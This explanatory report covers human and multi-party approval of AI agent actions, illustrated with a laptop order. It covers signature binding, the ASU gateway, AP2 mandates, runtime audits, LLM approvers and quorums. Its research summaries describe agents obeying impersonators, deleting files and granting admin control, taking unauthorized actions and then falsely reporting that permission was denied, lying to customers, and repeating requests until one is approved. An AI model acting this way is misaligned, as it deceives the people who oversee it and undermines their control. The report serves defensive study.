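Suppose asking the manager again takes $15 of her time, and a wrong order costs $500 to cancel. If she would catch every problem, asking again saves money on average when more than 3% of changes would alter her decision. If the company can't cancel the order and would lose the full $48,000, the threshold falls to about one change in 3,200. If she catches only half the problems because she has stopped reading the requests carefully, both thresholds double.

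That last possibility is realistic. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users switched to automatic approval more often than new users did. Frequent approval requests about harmless changes could encourage this, and the company would then lose the review it was trying to protect.

Strict automatic rules can also block nearly everything. Matrix has a rule that blocks a decision if required documents are missing. On Salas's own test cases, it caught every incomplete file and never blocked a complete one. On 30 cases prepared by separate AI agents, it blocked all 23 that AI reviewers had judged incomplete, but also all seven that they had judged complete. After Salas adjusted how the system interpreted the documents, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete cases.

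The company could reduce the number of requests by having the manager approve conditions along with the order. She might approve 40 laptops at no more than $1,200 each, provided the supplier's certificate is valid and the budget can cover the order. Software would check these conditions just before placing the order. A $5,000 chair purchase wouldn't trigger a new request, but a revoked certificate would stop the order.

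The software could fall back on a version check for facts that the manager saw but set no condition on, and ask her again if any of them changes. For instance, if the delivery date moved from Friday to the following month, no condition would fail, but she might have approved the order because new staff were starting on Monday.

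## Tying an approval to the exact action, 2026

Rechecking the facts behind an approval doesn't help much if nobody can tell exactly what the manager approved. Suppose she agrees to 40 laptops and the ordering agent submits an order for 400. If the system recorded only that she said yes to "the laptop order", her approval appears to cover both quantities. The system has to bind the approval, meaning tie it to one exact action, so that nobody can use it for another.

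### The European payment rule

EU law already requires a limited form of binding for online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which the EU published in March 2018, treats these payments as more exposed to fraud than others. It therefore makes banks and other payment firms link the code that authorizes a payment to that payment. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets four requirements:

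- The firm must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The firm may accept the code only for that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The firm must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Otherwise she could see $48,000 while the code covered $480,000.

A code for a batch of payments covers the total and the list of payees. On a plain reading, someone could move $10,000 from one payee to another without invalidating the code, because neither the total nor the list would change.

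Amount and payee are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but a purchase has other important details. If the ordering agent kept the $48,000 total but changed the delivery address, the payment code would still work. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives the example of an agent that finds a revised spreadsheet two minutes after an employee approves a purchase, then changes the quantity and destination. He argues that any material change should require a new decision, however reliably the system has identified the employee.

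### A gateway that keeps its own copy

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, preprint, October 2026) extends the payment rule to every detail of an agent's action. It sets two tests for an approval. An attacker who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action the system carries out. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the first test, because the agent controls the chat. An approval given on the manager's phone fails the second if the agent wrote the text of the request, because the description she approves may not match the order.

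Their design, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway is ordinary software on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The laptop order would go through six steps:

1. The ordering agent sends the gateway the order, along with an explanation if it wants to give one.
2. The gateway rewrites the order in a standard form and computes its hash. It leaves out the agent's explanation, and it refuses any order with a detail that the tool's definition doesn't list.
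3. The gateway checks the company's rules, which may allow the order, refuse it or require approval. This order needs approval, so the gateway stores it and gives the agent a reference number.
4. The manager opens a page on her phone that the gateway has written from the stored order.
5. If she approves, her phone signs a message that includes the order's hash. It uses a passkey, a credential whose secret key her device holds.
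6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway checks the approval, marks it as used, and sends the stored order to the supplier.

If the agent resubmits the details in step 6 and they differ from the stored order, the gateway rejects the request. Otherwise it sends its own copy, so the agent cannot change the order after the manager approves it.

Zhou and Zhang describe an earlier design, SUDP, that also ties approval to a standardized description and has a separate custodian carry out the operation. Kodathala and colleagues mainly contribute tests of how well the method works, and don't claim to have invented it.

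### 40 laptops or 400

Suppose the manager approves the first of these orders and the agent wants the second:

`{"amount":48000,"currency":"USD","item":"laptop","quantity":40,"supplier":"S-17"}`

`{"amount":48000,"currency":"USD","item":"laptop","quantity":400,"supplier":"S-17"}`

The two orders differ by only one zero, but their hashes are unrelated. ASU's hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 digits, each with 16 possible values, so two unrelated hashes match in about four places on average. The amount and payee are the same in both orders, so a code that met only the 2018 rule would work for either.

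The manager's phone signs

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

where h is the hash of the order, id is the approval's reference number, n is a random number for this approval, and g is the hash of any standing permission she is granting. The tag is a fixed label. Changing 40 to 400 changes h and therefore c, so her signature on the first order fails for the second.

The reference number distinguishes a retry from a repeat order, which the hash alone couldn't do in Fatmi's system. A later order for another 40 laptops gets a new reference number and needs its own approval.

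Each approval permits at most one execution but doesn't guarantee one. If the gateway marks the approval as used and then crashes, the supplier may never receive the order.

Ensuring that an approval is used only once also depends on a shared record. The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft rather than a standard, proposes signed approvals that an outsider can check without access to the company's systems. It notes that such a receipt can't prove that no other system has already used the approval. If two ordering systems accept the manager's signature and don't share a record, each could place the order once.

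The expiry time is part of ASU's description of the order, so extending it would change the hash. How long an approval should last depends on the action. In an example from UT Austin slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes. That would be too short if the 15 minutes started when the agent asked, since the manager may take a day to answer. Starting them when she approves gives her time to decide and still limits the time in which the facts could change before the order goes out.

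### Seven properties of a good approval

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval system needs:

1. The agent can't read, forge, answer, alter or reuse the approval.
2. The approver's signature covers the exact action that the system carries out.
3. Each approval expires and works at most once.
4. Trusted software writes everything the approver sees, except for one area marked as the agent's own explanation. Two different actions never look the same.
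5. Anyone with the approver's public key can check that her device signed the approval.
6. A standing permission covers only actions that match what she approved, apart from details she has explicitly left open within limits.
7. The agent can't get approval by sending requests until one succeeds.

The fourth property requires more than copying the order onto the screen. ASU lists every recipient in the title, marks invisible characters, and separates labels chosen by the agent from its own.

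The sixth applies when the manager ticks "allow similar". She could let the agent reorder laptops from the same supplier, up to a set price, without asking her each time. The permission also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a model. In their model, the attacker controls the agent completely and can start any number of sessions. Tamarin confirmed that each approval works at most once. It also proved that the system carries out only actions the approver agreed to, under three assumptions:

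- The approver decides from the trusted part of the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the real approver can register the first device in her name.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The third matters because a phone doesn't display the message that its passkey signs. An attacker who took over the page could show 40 laptops and have the phone sign an order for 400. The signature would be valid, and an auditor would conclude that the manager's phone had approved 400.

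The model also leaves out expiry. Kodathala and colleagues argue that the unique reference number already serves the purpose of expiry in the model. The number can prevent an approval from being used twice, but someone could still use an approval for the first time after it expires, so the proof doesn't show that the gateway refuses expired approvals.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

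Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier also signs, starting with a checkout that lists what the company will buy. The manager then signs two statements called mandates, one authorizing the purchase and the other the payment. Each mandate includes the hash of the supplier's signed checkout. If the checkout lists 40 laptops and a delivery address, and either is changed, the checkout no longer matches the hash in the mandates.

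The screen where she signs must not rely on a language model. The supplier and the payment firms must also check the mandates with ordinary, predictable code. Under UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, a seller that has agreed to use mandates must refuse to complete a checkout that lacks one.

AP2 also lets the manager approve an order in advance. She signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as a named supplier and a maximum price, and the agent later signs the specific order with its own key. The supplier checks that the order meets her conditions. AP2 recommends making an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

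The agent must not use an open mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker, so whoever checks the mandate also needs a record of earlier orders. When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's code, two payments that were each within a budget both passed unless the developer had added a running total.

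AP2 otherwise rejected every tested attempt to use a mandate for a different payment. Its sample display was weaker because it showed the payee's name while the mandate relied on the payee's identifier, so two payees with the same name would have looked identical.

### Microsoft's design and backchannel approval

The Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft, 2026) applies fixed rules to what agents do. Under a related Microsoft specification, a rule can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action, and the software running the agent enforces the result.

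According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit's approval design, ADR 0030, hashes the whole action, uses each approval only once, and blocks the action if a check fails. A language model's answer can't count as a human approval. In their tests, the toolkit refused an action whose details had changed after approval, and they judged it the strongest of the outside designs they tried.

The toolkit doesn't have the approver sign the action, and it leaves the display to whoever builds the application. It also formats some numbers differently from the common standard. For example, Python may write 48000.0 where the standard form is 48000, so a checker written in another language could compute a different hash. The order would then be refused, not carried out incorrectly.

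Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, is older and wasn't designed for agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how an application can request approval on a person's phone when she isn't using the application herself. In one example, a bank teller needs to confirm a customer's identity, so the application sends a request to an identity provider. The customer approves it on her phone, and the application receives an access token.

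The application can include a short message that appears on both devices to show the user that the two requests belong together. The message is optional, and the specification suggests a random code. If the manager saw the same code on her computer and phone, she would know that she was answering the right request, but not whether it was for 40 laptops or 400. ConnectID (2026), an Australian profile of CIBA, requires a readable statement of purpose for one type of request. This gives the user more information than a code, but the application still writes it.

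CIBA can also require a secret code from the user before anyone can send a request to her phone. This would help prevent unwanted requests as long as the agent hasn't learned the code.

### What ten agent runtimes do by default

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build and run agents. They ran nine and reviewed the code of the tenth. The totals below differ because two runtimes had two kinds of approval step and the researchers could not measure every property in every runtime.

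In three of eight cases, the runtime carried out only the action the person approved: OpenAI's Agents SDK, the code approval step in AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol's Python package. Google's ADK was partly successful. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval step in CrewAI didn't tie the approval to the action's exact details, so those could change after the person approved it and before it ran.

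The limit of one use per approval was also unreliable. In five of seven cases, the runtime's only record that an approval had been used was in the workflow's saved state. If the company restored a save from before that use, the approval became valid again and the action could run twice. This is a serious gap because restoring a save is a normal way to recover from a crash.

None of the seven cases measured for request volume had a limit, and no runtime appeared to produce a signed record that an outsider could check.

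The audit covers what developers get by default. A careful developer could add many of the missing checks, and Kodathala and colleagues didn't test commercial programming agents such as Claude Code. But at least one product has shipped with similar gaps. *ADR-132* (2026), by the maintainers of the content management system TYPO3, describes agent software that could carry out a destructive action without any record of who had approved it. One of the software's interfaces checked that a request was still the one under review, but another did not.

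### Language models as approvers

Some products have a language model approve actions instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in this role, using 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Each model saw the user's original instruction and either the agent's description of the action or a trusted display like ASU's.

The models refused 30% of bad requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted display, and every model improved. In one case, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent's email was also addressed to a second person. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the second recipient. All 15 refused it when shown the trusted display, which listed both recipients.

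The low score with the agent's description was partly built into the test, because many descriptions left out exactly what was wrong with the request and nothing else on the screen revealed it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reviewers need accurate information than that the models reviewed badly. Even with the trusted display, the models missed 12% of the bad requests in which a visible detail was wrong but plausible.

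The models refused no harmless requests when they saw the agent's description, but they refused 16% with the trusted display. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text for the contents of emails and files. The models often objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the real report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

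The difference matters because most real requests are probably harmless. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests and 100 are bad. A reviewer with the measured rates would catch 98 of the bad ones but also refuse 1,584 harmless ones. At the 2% rate, it would refuse 198 harmless ones. In real use it would probably refuse fewer, because the harmless requests the researchers chose for the test looked suspicious.

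### Simulated people and a second device

Kodathala and colleagues used simple rules to simulate the approvers in their experiments instead of recruiting people. For example, they assumed that an approver misses a small change to an email address one time in five.

Binding didn't depend much on these assumptions. When the approval wasn't tied to an action, every attempt to change the action afterwards succeeded, and with ASU none did. The benefit of the trusted display depended on whether the simulated approver read it. On 609 test cases in which the agent lied about its action, an approver who compared the screen with the task let through 54% of bad actions with the agent's description and 3% with ASU's display. If the approver believed the agent's explanation, ASU let through 54% as well. Removing the explanation from the screen cut this to 5%, which is a good reason to leave it out. (It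 made almost no difference to the language models, which relied on the trusted details.)

Another test compared the full display with one that showed only the payee and the amount, the two details the 2018 payment rule requires. The smaller display let through 20% of bad actions, while the full display let through 6%.

Asking for approval on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over using a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The results were identical in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. But the experiments never let an attacker take over the computer's display, which is the main danger a separate phone protects against, so they don't show whether the phone is worth using. A company might still want one for the signature, which an outsider can check.

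Standing permissions helped a fairly attentive approver but hurt a careless one. With the careless approver, bad requests succeeded 70% of the time, up from 30%, because one mistaken tap also approved later actions.

### Too many requests

Even a good approver makes mistakes, so an agent that keeps asking may eventually get a bad request approved. If the manager wrongly approves one bad request in five, the chance of at least one approval is 49% after three bad requests and more than 99% after 30. In the simulations, agents that kept asking always succeeded when there were no limits on requests. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but 45% to 60% of attempts to win approval by repeated asking still succeeded under these limits.

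Asking for approval less often could make people more careful, but it also lets the agent do more without approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with every request. Bad actions succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The approver made far fewer mistakes under the second policy, but the company was hardly any safer because 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The best policy changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

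Anthropic's figures on automatic approval in Claude Code come from real users, but they don't show how often people approved requests they should have refused.

Tsipursky suggests that companies test this by having an agent present a convincing purchase request and quietly change one important term, then measuring how many employees notice. To measure fatigue, the company could show the changed request to some employees at the start of the day and to others after 50 routine approvals. Kodathala and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

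## False approvals and the use of several approvers, 2026

Binding an approval to one exact order doesn't help if the manager never gave the approval, or gave it because of false information. An agent may report that she approved the laptops when she has never seen the request. Checking her signature would catch this, but it wouldn't catch a case where she signed the correct order because someone told her, falsely, that the supplier's certificate was valid. A company that doesn't want to rely on one person can ask several, but it then has to decide what happens when they disagree.

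### Mistaking a name for authority

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, accounts on the chat service Discord, and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners, refusing some requests that looked suspicious but complying with most others. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. The agents seemed to judge a request by how harmful it looked rather than by whether the person had the right to make it.

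In another test, a researcher used the owner's display name. In a channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the name was attached to the wrong account and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its own files and gave the researcher administrative control. The agent lacked an identity check that worked in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, but not every service has a reliable one.

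The study was designed to find weaknesses in early-stage software, so it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. Identifying the sender would solve only part of the problem. Even if the ordering agent could confirm that the laptop manager wrote "finance has approved this", it would still have no evidence of what finance decided.

### Asking permission afterwards

Sometimes the agent itself creates the false impression. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes agents that take an unauthorized action and then ask permission as if they hadn't acted. When the approver refuses, the agents report that they couldn't complete the action because they were denied permission. If the ordering agent did this, the manager would refuse an order that the supplier had already accepted, and the agent's report would suggest that she had stopped it.

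These episodes come from a benchmark with simulated tools, not a deployed product. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether an action is allowed. Four models whose internals researchers can inspect took the action in 2% to 13% of runs after reading the fact that forbade it.

Across 1,081 such violations, the agent's final report was false 70% of the time if it had asked for permission afterwards and 8% of the time if it hadn't. Part of this gap comes from differences between the models. Muse often asked afterwards, but about 70% of its reports were false whether it asked or not. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that a late request made a false report 2.8 times as likely.

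In a set of customer service tasks, four Claude and GPT models made 227 changes that broke the rules. Before 26% of these changes, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that she had booked within the last 24 hours. The agents never did this before the 667 changes that the rules allowed.

Among agents that had asked for approval after acting, an accurate log of their actions reduced the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. The approver therefore needs a request written by trusted software, as in ASU, and the request must also show whether the order is waiting or has already gone out.

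Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a way to involve the approver before the action. Their software uses a model's internal activity to predict unauthorized actions. At the first warning, it steers the model towards a different choice, and at later ones it requests approval before anything runs. When they restarted runs of Google's Gemma 4 from just before a violation, the software reduced the share that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed its authorized tasks. However, the simulated approver always applied the correct rule, which a busy manager might not do. If a company already knows that an action needs approval, withholding access to the tool until the approval arrives is simpler.

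### The authority cut

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* describes how such a check can work when several people must sign. An agent that passes on an approval hasn't signed it, as in the paper's reimbursement example.

Suppose the company requires any two of three people to sign a laptop order: the manager (M), the finance director (F) and the head of IT (T). The sets of signers that can authorize it are {M, F}, {M, T} and {F, T}, along with all three together. The ordering tool accepts a proof only if it passes three checks:

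- The signatures cover this exact order.
- They are recent enough.
- The people who signed include every member of at least one of these sets.

If the manager signs twice, she still counts as one signer. The tool refuses the order if it arrives with her signature and a chat message saying that finance agrees.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest set that can authorize an action. If 𝒬 is the collection of these sets for action x, the cut is

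κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬.

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to control to get a false claim approved. It is one for a single signer and two for a two-of-three rule. An exception can lower it. If the chief executive may approve an urgent order alone, the cut is one, even if two people sign nearly every order.

Two rules with the same cut can have different risks. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being away.

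| Who must sign | Authority cut | Chance that enough signers are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Two named people | 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |

If two named people must both approve an order, an attacker has to compromise both, but one absence stops the order. A rule that accepts any two of three approvers is slightly easier to attack but much less likely to delay a purchase.

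### Half the requests had no valid proof

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* tested four models on 48 synthetic tasks involving actions such as paying a claim. In 240 trials per model, the action was falsely described as approved and the proof of approval was invalid. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in 54.2% of these trials, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

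The tool carried out none of these requests. The design guaranteed this, because the researchers had built a gate that refuses every invalid proof and left no way around it. The more informative result is how often two of the models would have acted without the gate. A company would see this only if it recorded proposed actions as well as executed ones.

After each of the 257 refusals, the agent received an up-to-date record and chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. This fits Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that agents retry less often when a refusal comes with current data.

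### Valid signatures on a false claim

A gate that checks signatures doesn't check whether the signed claims are true. In another test, Llama received false claims signed by compromised signers. All of the actions went through when there were enough signatures, and none did when there were too few. Only Llama took part in the full test because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary check of their behaviour, so the result illustrates how the rule works but provides little evidence about other models.

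A signature can also make an agent more likely to act on a claim without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. In a test with Claude and Nemotron, adding a signed delegation raised the share of trials in which they requested the action by 33 to 42 percentage points. The increase was similar for true and false claims because the agents had no way to check the facts. Requiring more signatures can make an agent less likely to act, even on true claims. In a separate test that required two of three signatures, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

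The authority cut also assumes that honest people never sign false claims, but they can be mistaken. If the certificate issuer's website wrongly lists the laptop supplier's certificate as valid, the manager and the finance director may both read it and sign. The false claim then passes without any compromised signers. Adding a third person who reads the same website wouldn't help.

The company could have each person check something different. The manager could confirm that staff need the laptops, the finance director could check the budget, and the head of IT could contact the certificate issuer. But a two-of-three rule would then let the order through with one check missing. If every check is necessary, the company needs all three signatures and has to accept more delays.

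### Votes, ties and vetoes

If all three signers are doing the same job, a two-of-three rule also settles disagreements. The order goes ahead if the manager and the finance director say yes and the head of IT says no. That could be a mistake if only the head of IT knows that the laptops can't run the company's software.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that guards against false approvals by giving some reviewers a veto. Several AI agents review each proposed change to a company's cloud computers. The system adds up the yes votes, giving more weight to reviewers with a better record on that kind of change, and requires a higher total for riskier changes. A confident no from a reviewer in a critical role, such as security, blocks the change whatever the total. In tests, removing the vetoes raised the share of unsafe changes approved from 0.3% to 3.7% and lowered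 the share of safe changes refused only from 3.1% to 2.6%.

Votes among approvers also need a rule for ties. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw they found in their own voting system, in which agents judge whether evidence supports a claim. In their example, five honest agents find the evidence insufficient and three find that it supports the claim. Two dishonest agents also vote "support", which ties the vote at five each. Because the tie-break rule favours "support", the system issues a valid certificate for the view that most honest agents rejected. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning side to lead by at least one vote. If a vote on a purchase is tied, the order should not be placed.

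A yes-or-no vote can also approve a poor option when better ones exist. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) give an example in which four of seven agents accept one agent's mediocre answer, although others had produced better ones. In their system, a separate group of agents scores every answer. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point very far, so the method works only if most of the scoring agents are honest. The laptop company could use it to choose between suppliers, and then ask people to approve the resulting order.

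### Byzantine agreement

Counting votes is easy if everyone sends them to one trusted gate. Reaching the same decision by exchanging messages is harder, because a dishonest participant can tell the others different things. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a problem about generals that Lamport and two colleagues described in 1982. In Byzantine agreement, one participant sends a decision to the others. All the honest participants must then reach the same decision, and it must be the sender's if the sender is honest.

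If up to f of n participants may be Byzantine and they can't sign their messages, agreement requires

n ≥ 3f + 1.

One dishonest participant therefore requires a group of at least four, and two require seven.

Three people aren't enough if one of them may be lying. Suppose the manager tells the finance director and the head of IT her decision, and the two compare what they heard. The finance director heard "approve", but the head of IT says he heard "reject". The finance director can't tell whether the manager gave two answers or the head of IT is lying. Because the manager may be honest, the finance director has to follow what she told him and approve. If the head of IT really did hear "reject", he has to reject for the same reason. So if the manager is the liar, the two honest people make different decisions.

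With a fourth person, the other three can compare what the manager told them and follow the majority. If she lied, all three have the same reports and reach the same decision. If one of the three is lying, the other two still have a majority of true reports.

Signatures solve the problem for three people, as long as messages arrive within a known time. The head of IT can't invent a signed statement from the manager, and if anyone signs two contradictory statements, the others can compare them. But Xu and colleagues note that the limit of 3f + 1 still applies when nobody knows how long a message may take. Because f participants may never reply, the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member has to be honest, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

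This matters for the laptops if the company has two ordering systems with no shared record. Under the two-of-three rule, a dishonest manager could sign an order to one supplier with the finance director and an order to another with the head of IT. Each order would have two valid signatures, and the company would buy 80 laptops. With four signers and three signatures required, any two valid orders would share at least two signers. At least one of those signers would be honest and refuse to sign the second order.

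If every order goes through one trusted gate that keeps a record, three signers are enough to handle one dishonest signer when two signatures are required. The dishonest signer can't approve an order alone, and the other two can still approve a legitimate one. To handle f dishonest signers, the gate needs 2f + 1 signers and must require f + 1 signatures. Using the gate reduces the number of signers needed, but the company has to trust it completely.

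### Can agents reach agreement by talking?

The usual protocols for Byzantine agreement assume that honest participants follow fixed rules exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what happens when language models decide for themselves how to reach agreement. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice to the others, and voted on whether to stop. The agents succeeded if they stopped within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number.

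Even when all the agents were honest, they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Agents using the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and those using the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some participants might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

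In most of the failures, the agents ran out of rounds without agreeing. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, the groups succeeded even less often, but they rarely stopped on an invalid result.

Both models were small, and more capable ones might do much better. But when all the agents are honest, ordinary software can solve the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. A company that wants several agents to review an order can therefore have each one submit a vote and let a program count the votes, so the agents never have to agree on when to stop.

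Stalling is usually safer than approving the wrong order, but while the approvers are stuck, nobody else can use the reserved $48,000. The workflow needs a deadline, after which it treats the order as refused and releases the money.

### Approvers that share a model

A quorum is the number or set of approvers whose joint approval is required. Its benefit depends on the approvers making different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a share p of bad requests, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is

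p² + ρp(1 − p).

The two reviewers in the earlier example each missed one bad request in ten. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of bad requests get past both, halfway between the 1% for unrelated mistakes and the 10% for identical ones.

He and Yu measured this kind of overlap. They wrote 500 scenarios of changes to cloud systems, some of them dangerous, such as deleting a database's only backup. They tested their prototype five times on each of 120 unsafe changes.

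| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several agents on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Several agents on different models and with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The group that shared a model was no better at stopping unsafe changes than a single agent checking its own work. But every agent in that group used a small, fast model, while the mixed group included larger ones, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from weaker reviewers instead of shared mistakes.

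A second analysis gives some evidence that shared mistakes lead to more false approvals. In it, He and Yu used the recorded votes to simulate groups whose members' mistakes overlapped to different degrees. The group that used a single model would have approved 4.9% of unsafe changes if its members' mistakes were unrelated and 21.0% if they overlapped completely. For the mixed group, the figures were 0.1% and 8.4%. These results depend on the statistical model behind the simulation, but each comparison uses the same reviewers.

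Using different models wasn't enough on its own, either. When He and Yu replaced the reviewers' specialist roles with general instructions, the system approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and refused 15.1% of safe ones. A company that uses three different models as approvers but gives them all the same short prompt could lose much of the benefit.

The 0.3% figure represents about two mistakes in 600 trials. The researchers wrote the scenarios and decided which changes were unsafe, so a real company should expect a different rate. Having seven reviewers check each of the riskiest changes typically took about four seconds and cost about eight cents. That would be a small addition to a $48,000 purchase, although the tests didn't include any purchases.

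### The two-person check in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires two approvers for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a door lock that recognises an employee's face.

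The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the check in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as by leading to a wrongful arrest. The requirement applies from December 2027.

The Act requires people to do the checking, so two AI agents wouldn't satisfy it, whichever models they used. But two people can also make the same mistake. The Act's preamble allows them to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. If both see the same blurred photograph next to the same high match score, the second may confirm what the first one saw. The check would be stronger if the second person judged the photographs without seeing the score or the first person's answer.

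## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result, 2026

A company can check every signature and every fact behind an order and still miss a purchase that the manager should have seen. Suppose the ordering agent buys the 40 laptops in two $24,000 orders of 20. Neither order reaches the $25,000 approval limit, so the manager never considers the $48,000 purchase.

The agent may not have been trying to avoid her. The supplier may have had only 20 laptops in stock on the first day, or the agent may have split the order after a timeout. It hasn't technically broken the rule, which applies to each order rather than to the whole purchase. The company needs a second rule for the total, and a way to apply it.

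### Four ways to comply at every step and still fail

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of failure by three conditions: each step has its own policy, each step follows that policy, and the run as a whole breaks a policy that covers the entire workflow. The paper describes four types, each with its own repair.

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
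| Cumulative sum violation | An agent may spend $100 per purchase and $250 a day, and makes three purchases of $90 | Keep a running total and check it |
| Threshold laundering | Accounts with more than $250,000 of past losses must go to a manager. The check runs at $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check on the final figure |
| Authority creep | Earlier steps shrink the count that decides who reviews a case | Recount from the original evidence |
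| Context collapse | A chain of summaries drops facts that the reviewer needed | Go back to the original documents |

If a rule limited total spending, the split laptop order would be a cumulative sum violation. Threshold laundering is similar to a stale approval, and a commit guard would catch it by rechecking the total just before the action takes effect.

Context collapse can mislead even a careful reviewer. In the paper's example, an insurance application contains five facts that together support a closer look, including pending litigation and a large past loss. The application passes through a series of summaries, each faithful to the one before it, but only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter, who approves the application. One summary keeps the $180,000 loss but drops the words "under investigation". Ma and colleagues' simulated discount request lost its qualifications in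 a similar way. Comparing the decision with the original documents would catch the problem, but it could take nearly as much work as making the decision by hand.

### Four exceptions become one

The main example of authority creep also comes from insurance. An insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning that someone with more authority has to decide it. Software reads an application and flags four possible exceptions: an expired certificate, a confused record of two locations, a past loss that nobody has classified, and a floor area that doesn't match. The application then goes through four more steps:

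1. A step that standardizes property records decides that the two locations are the same building, which leaves three exceptions.
2. A step that reconciles past losses finds that the loss duplicates a claim already on file, which leaves two.
3. A step that judges materiality finds the floor area within a 5% tolerance, which leaves one.
4. The router compares one with three and doesn't escalate.

No step had the authority to determine who should review the application, but their combined effect did. Kurady and colleagues count a case as genuine only if no single change is enough to alter the outcome. This case meets that test because any one removal would leave three exceptions, and the application would still escalate. The second removal takes the count below three, whichever step makes it, so blaming that step would mean blaming it for running second.

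Kurady and colleagues exclude corrections of plain errors, such as deleting a record that a retry created twice, and include only judgment calls that could reasonably have gone the other way. By that standard, their example is doubtful. If the two locations are one building and the loss is a duplicate, two of the exceptions never existed. The 5% tolerance is part of the insurer's policy, so the third was arguably never material. That would leave one exception, and the router's decision would be correct. The example shows a violation only if at least two of the three removals were judgment calls that should have gone the other way.

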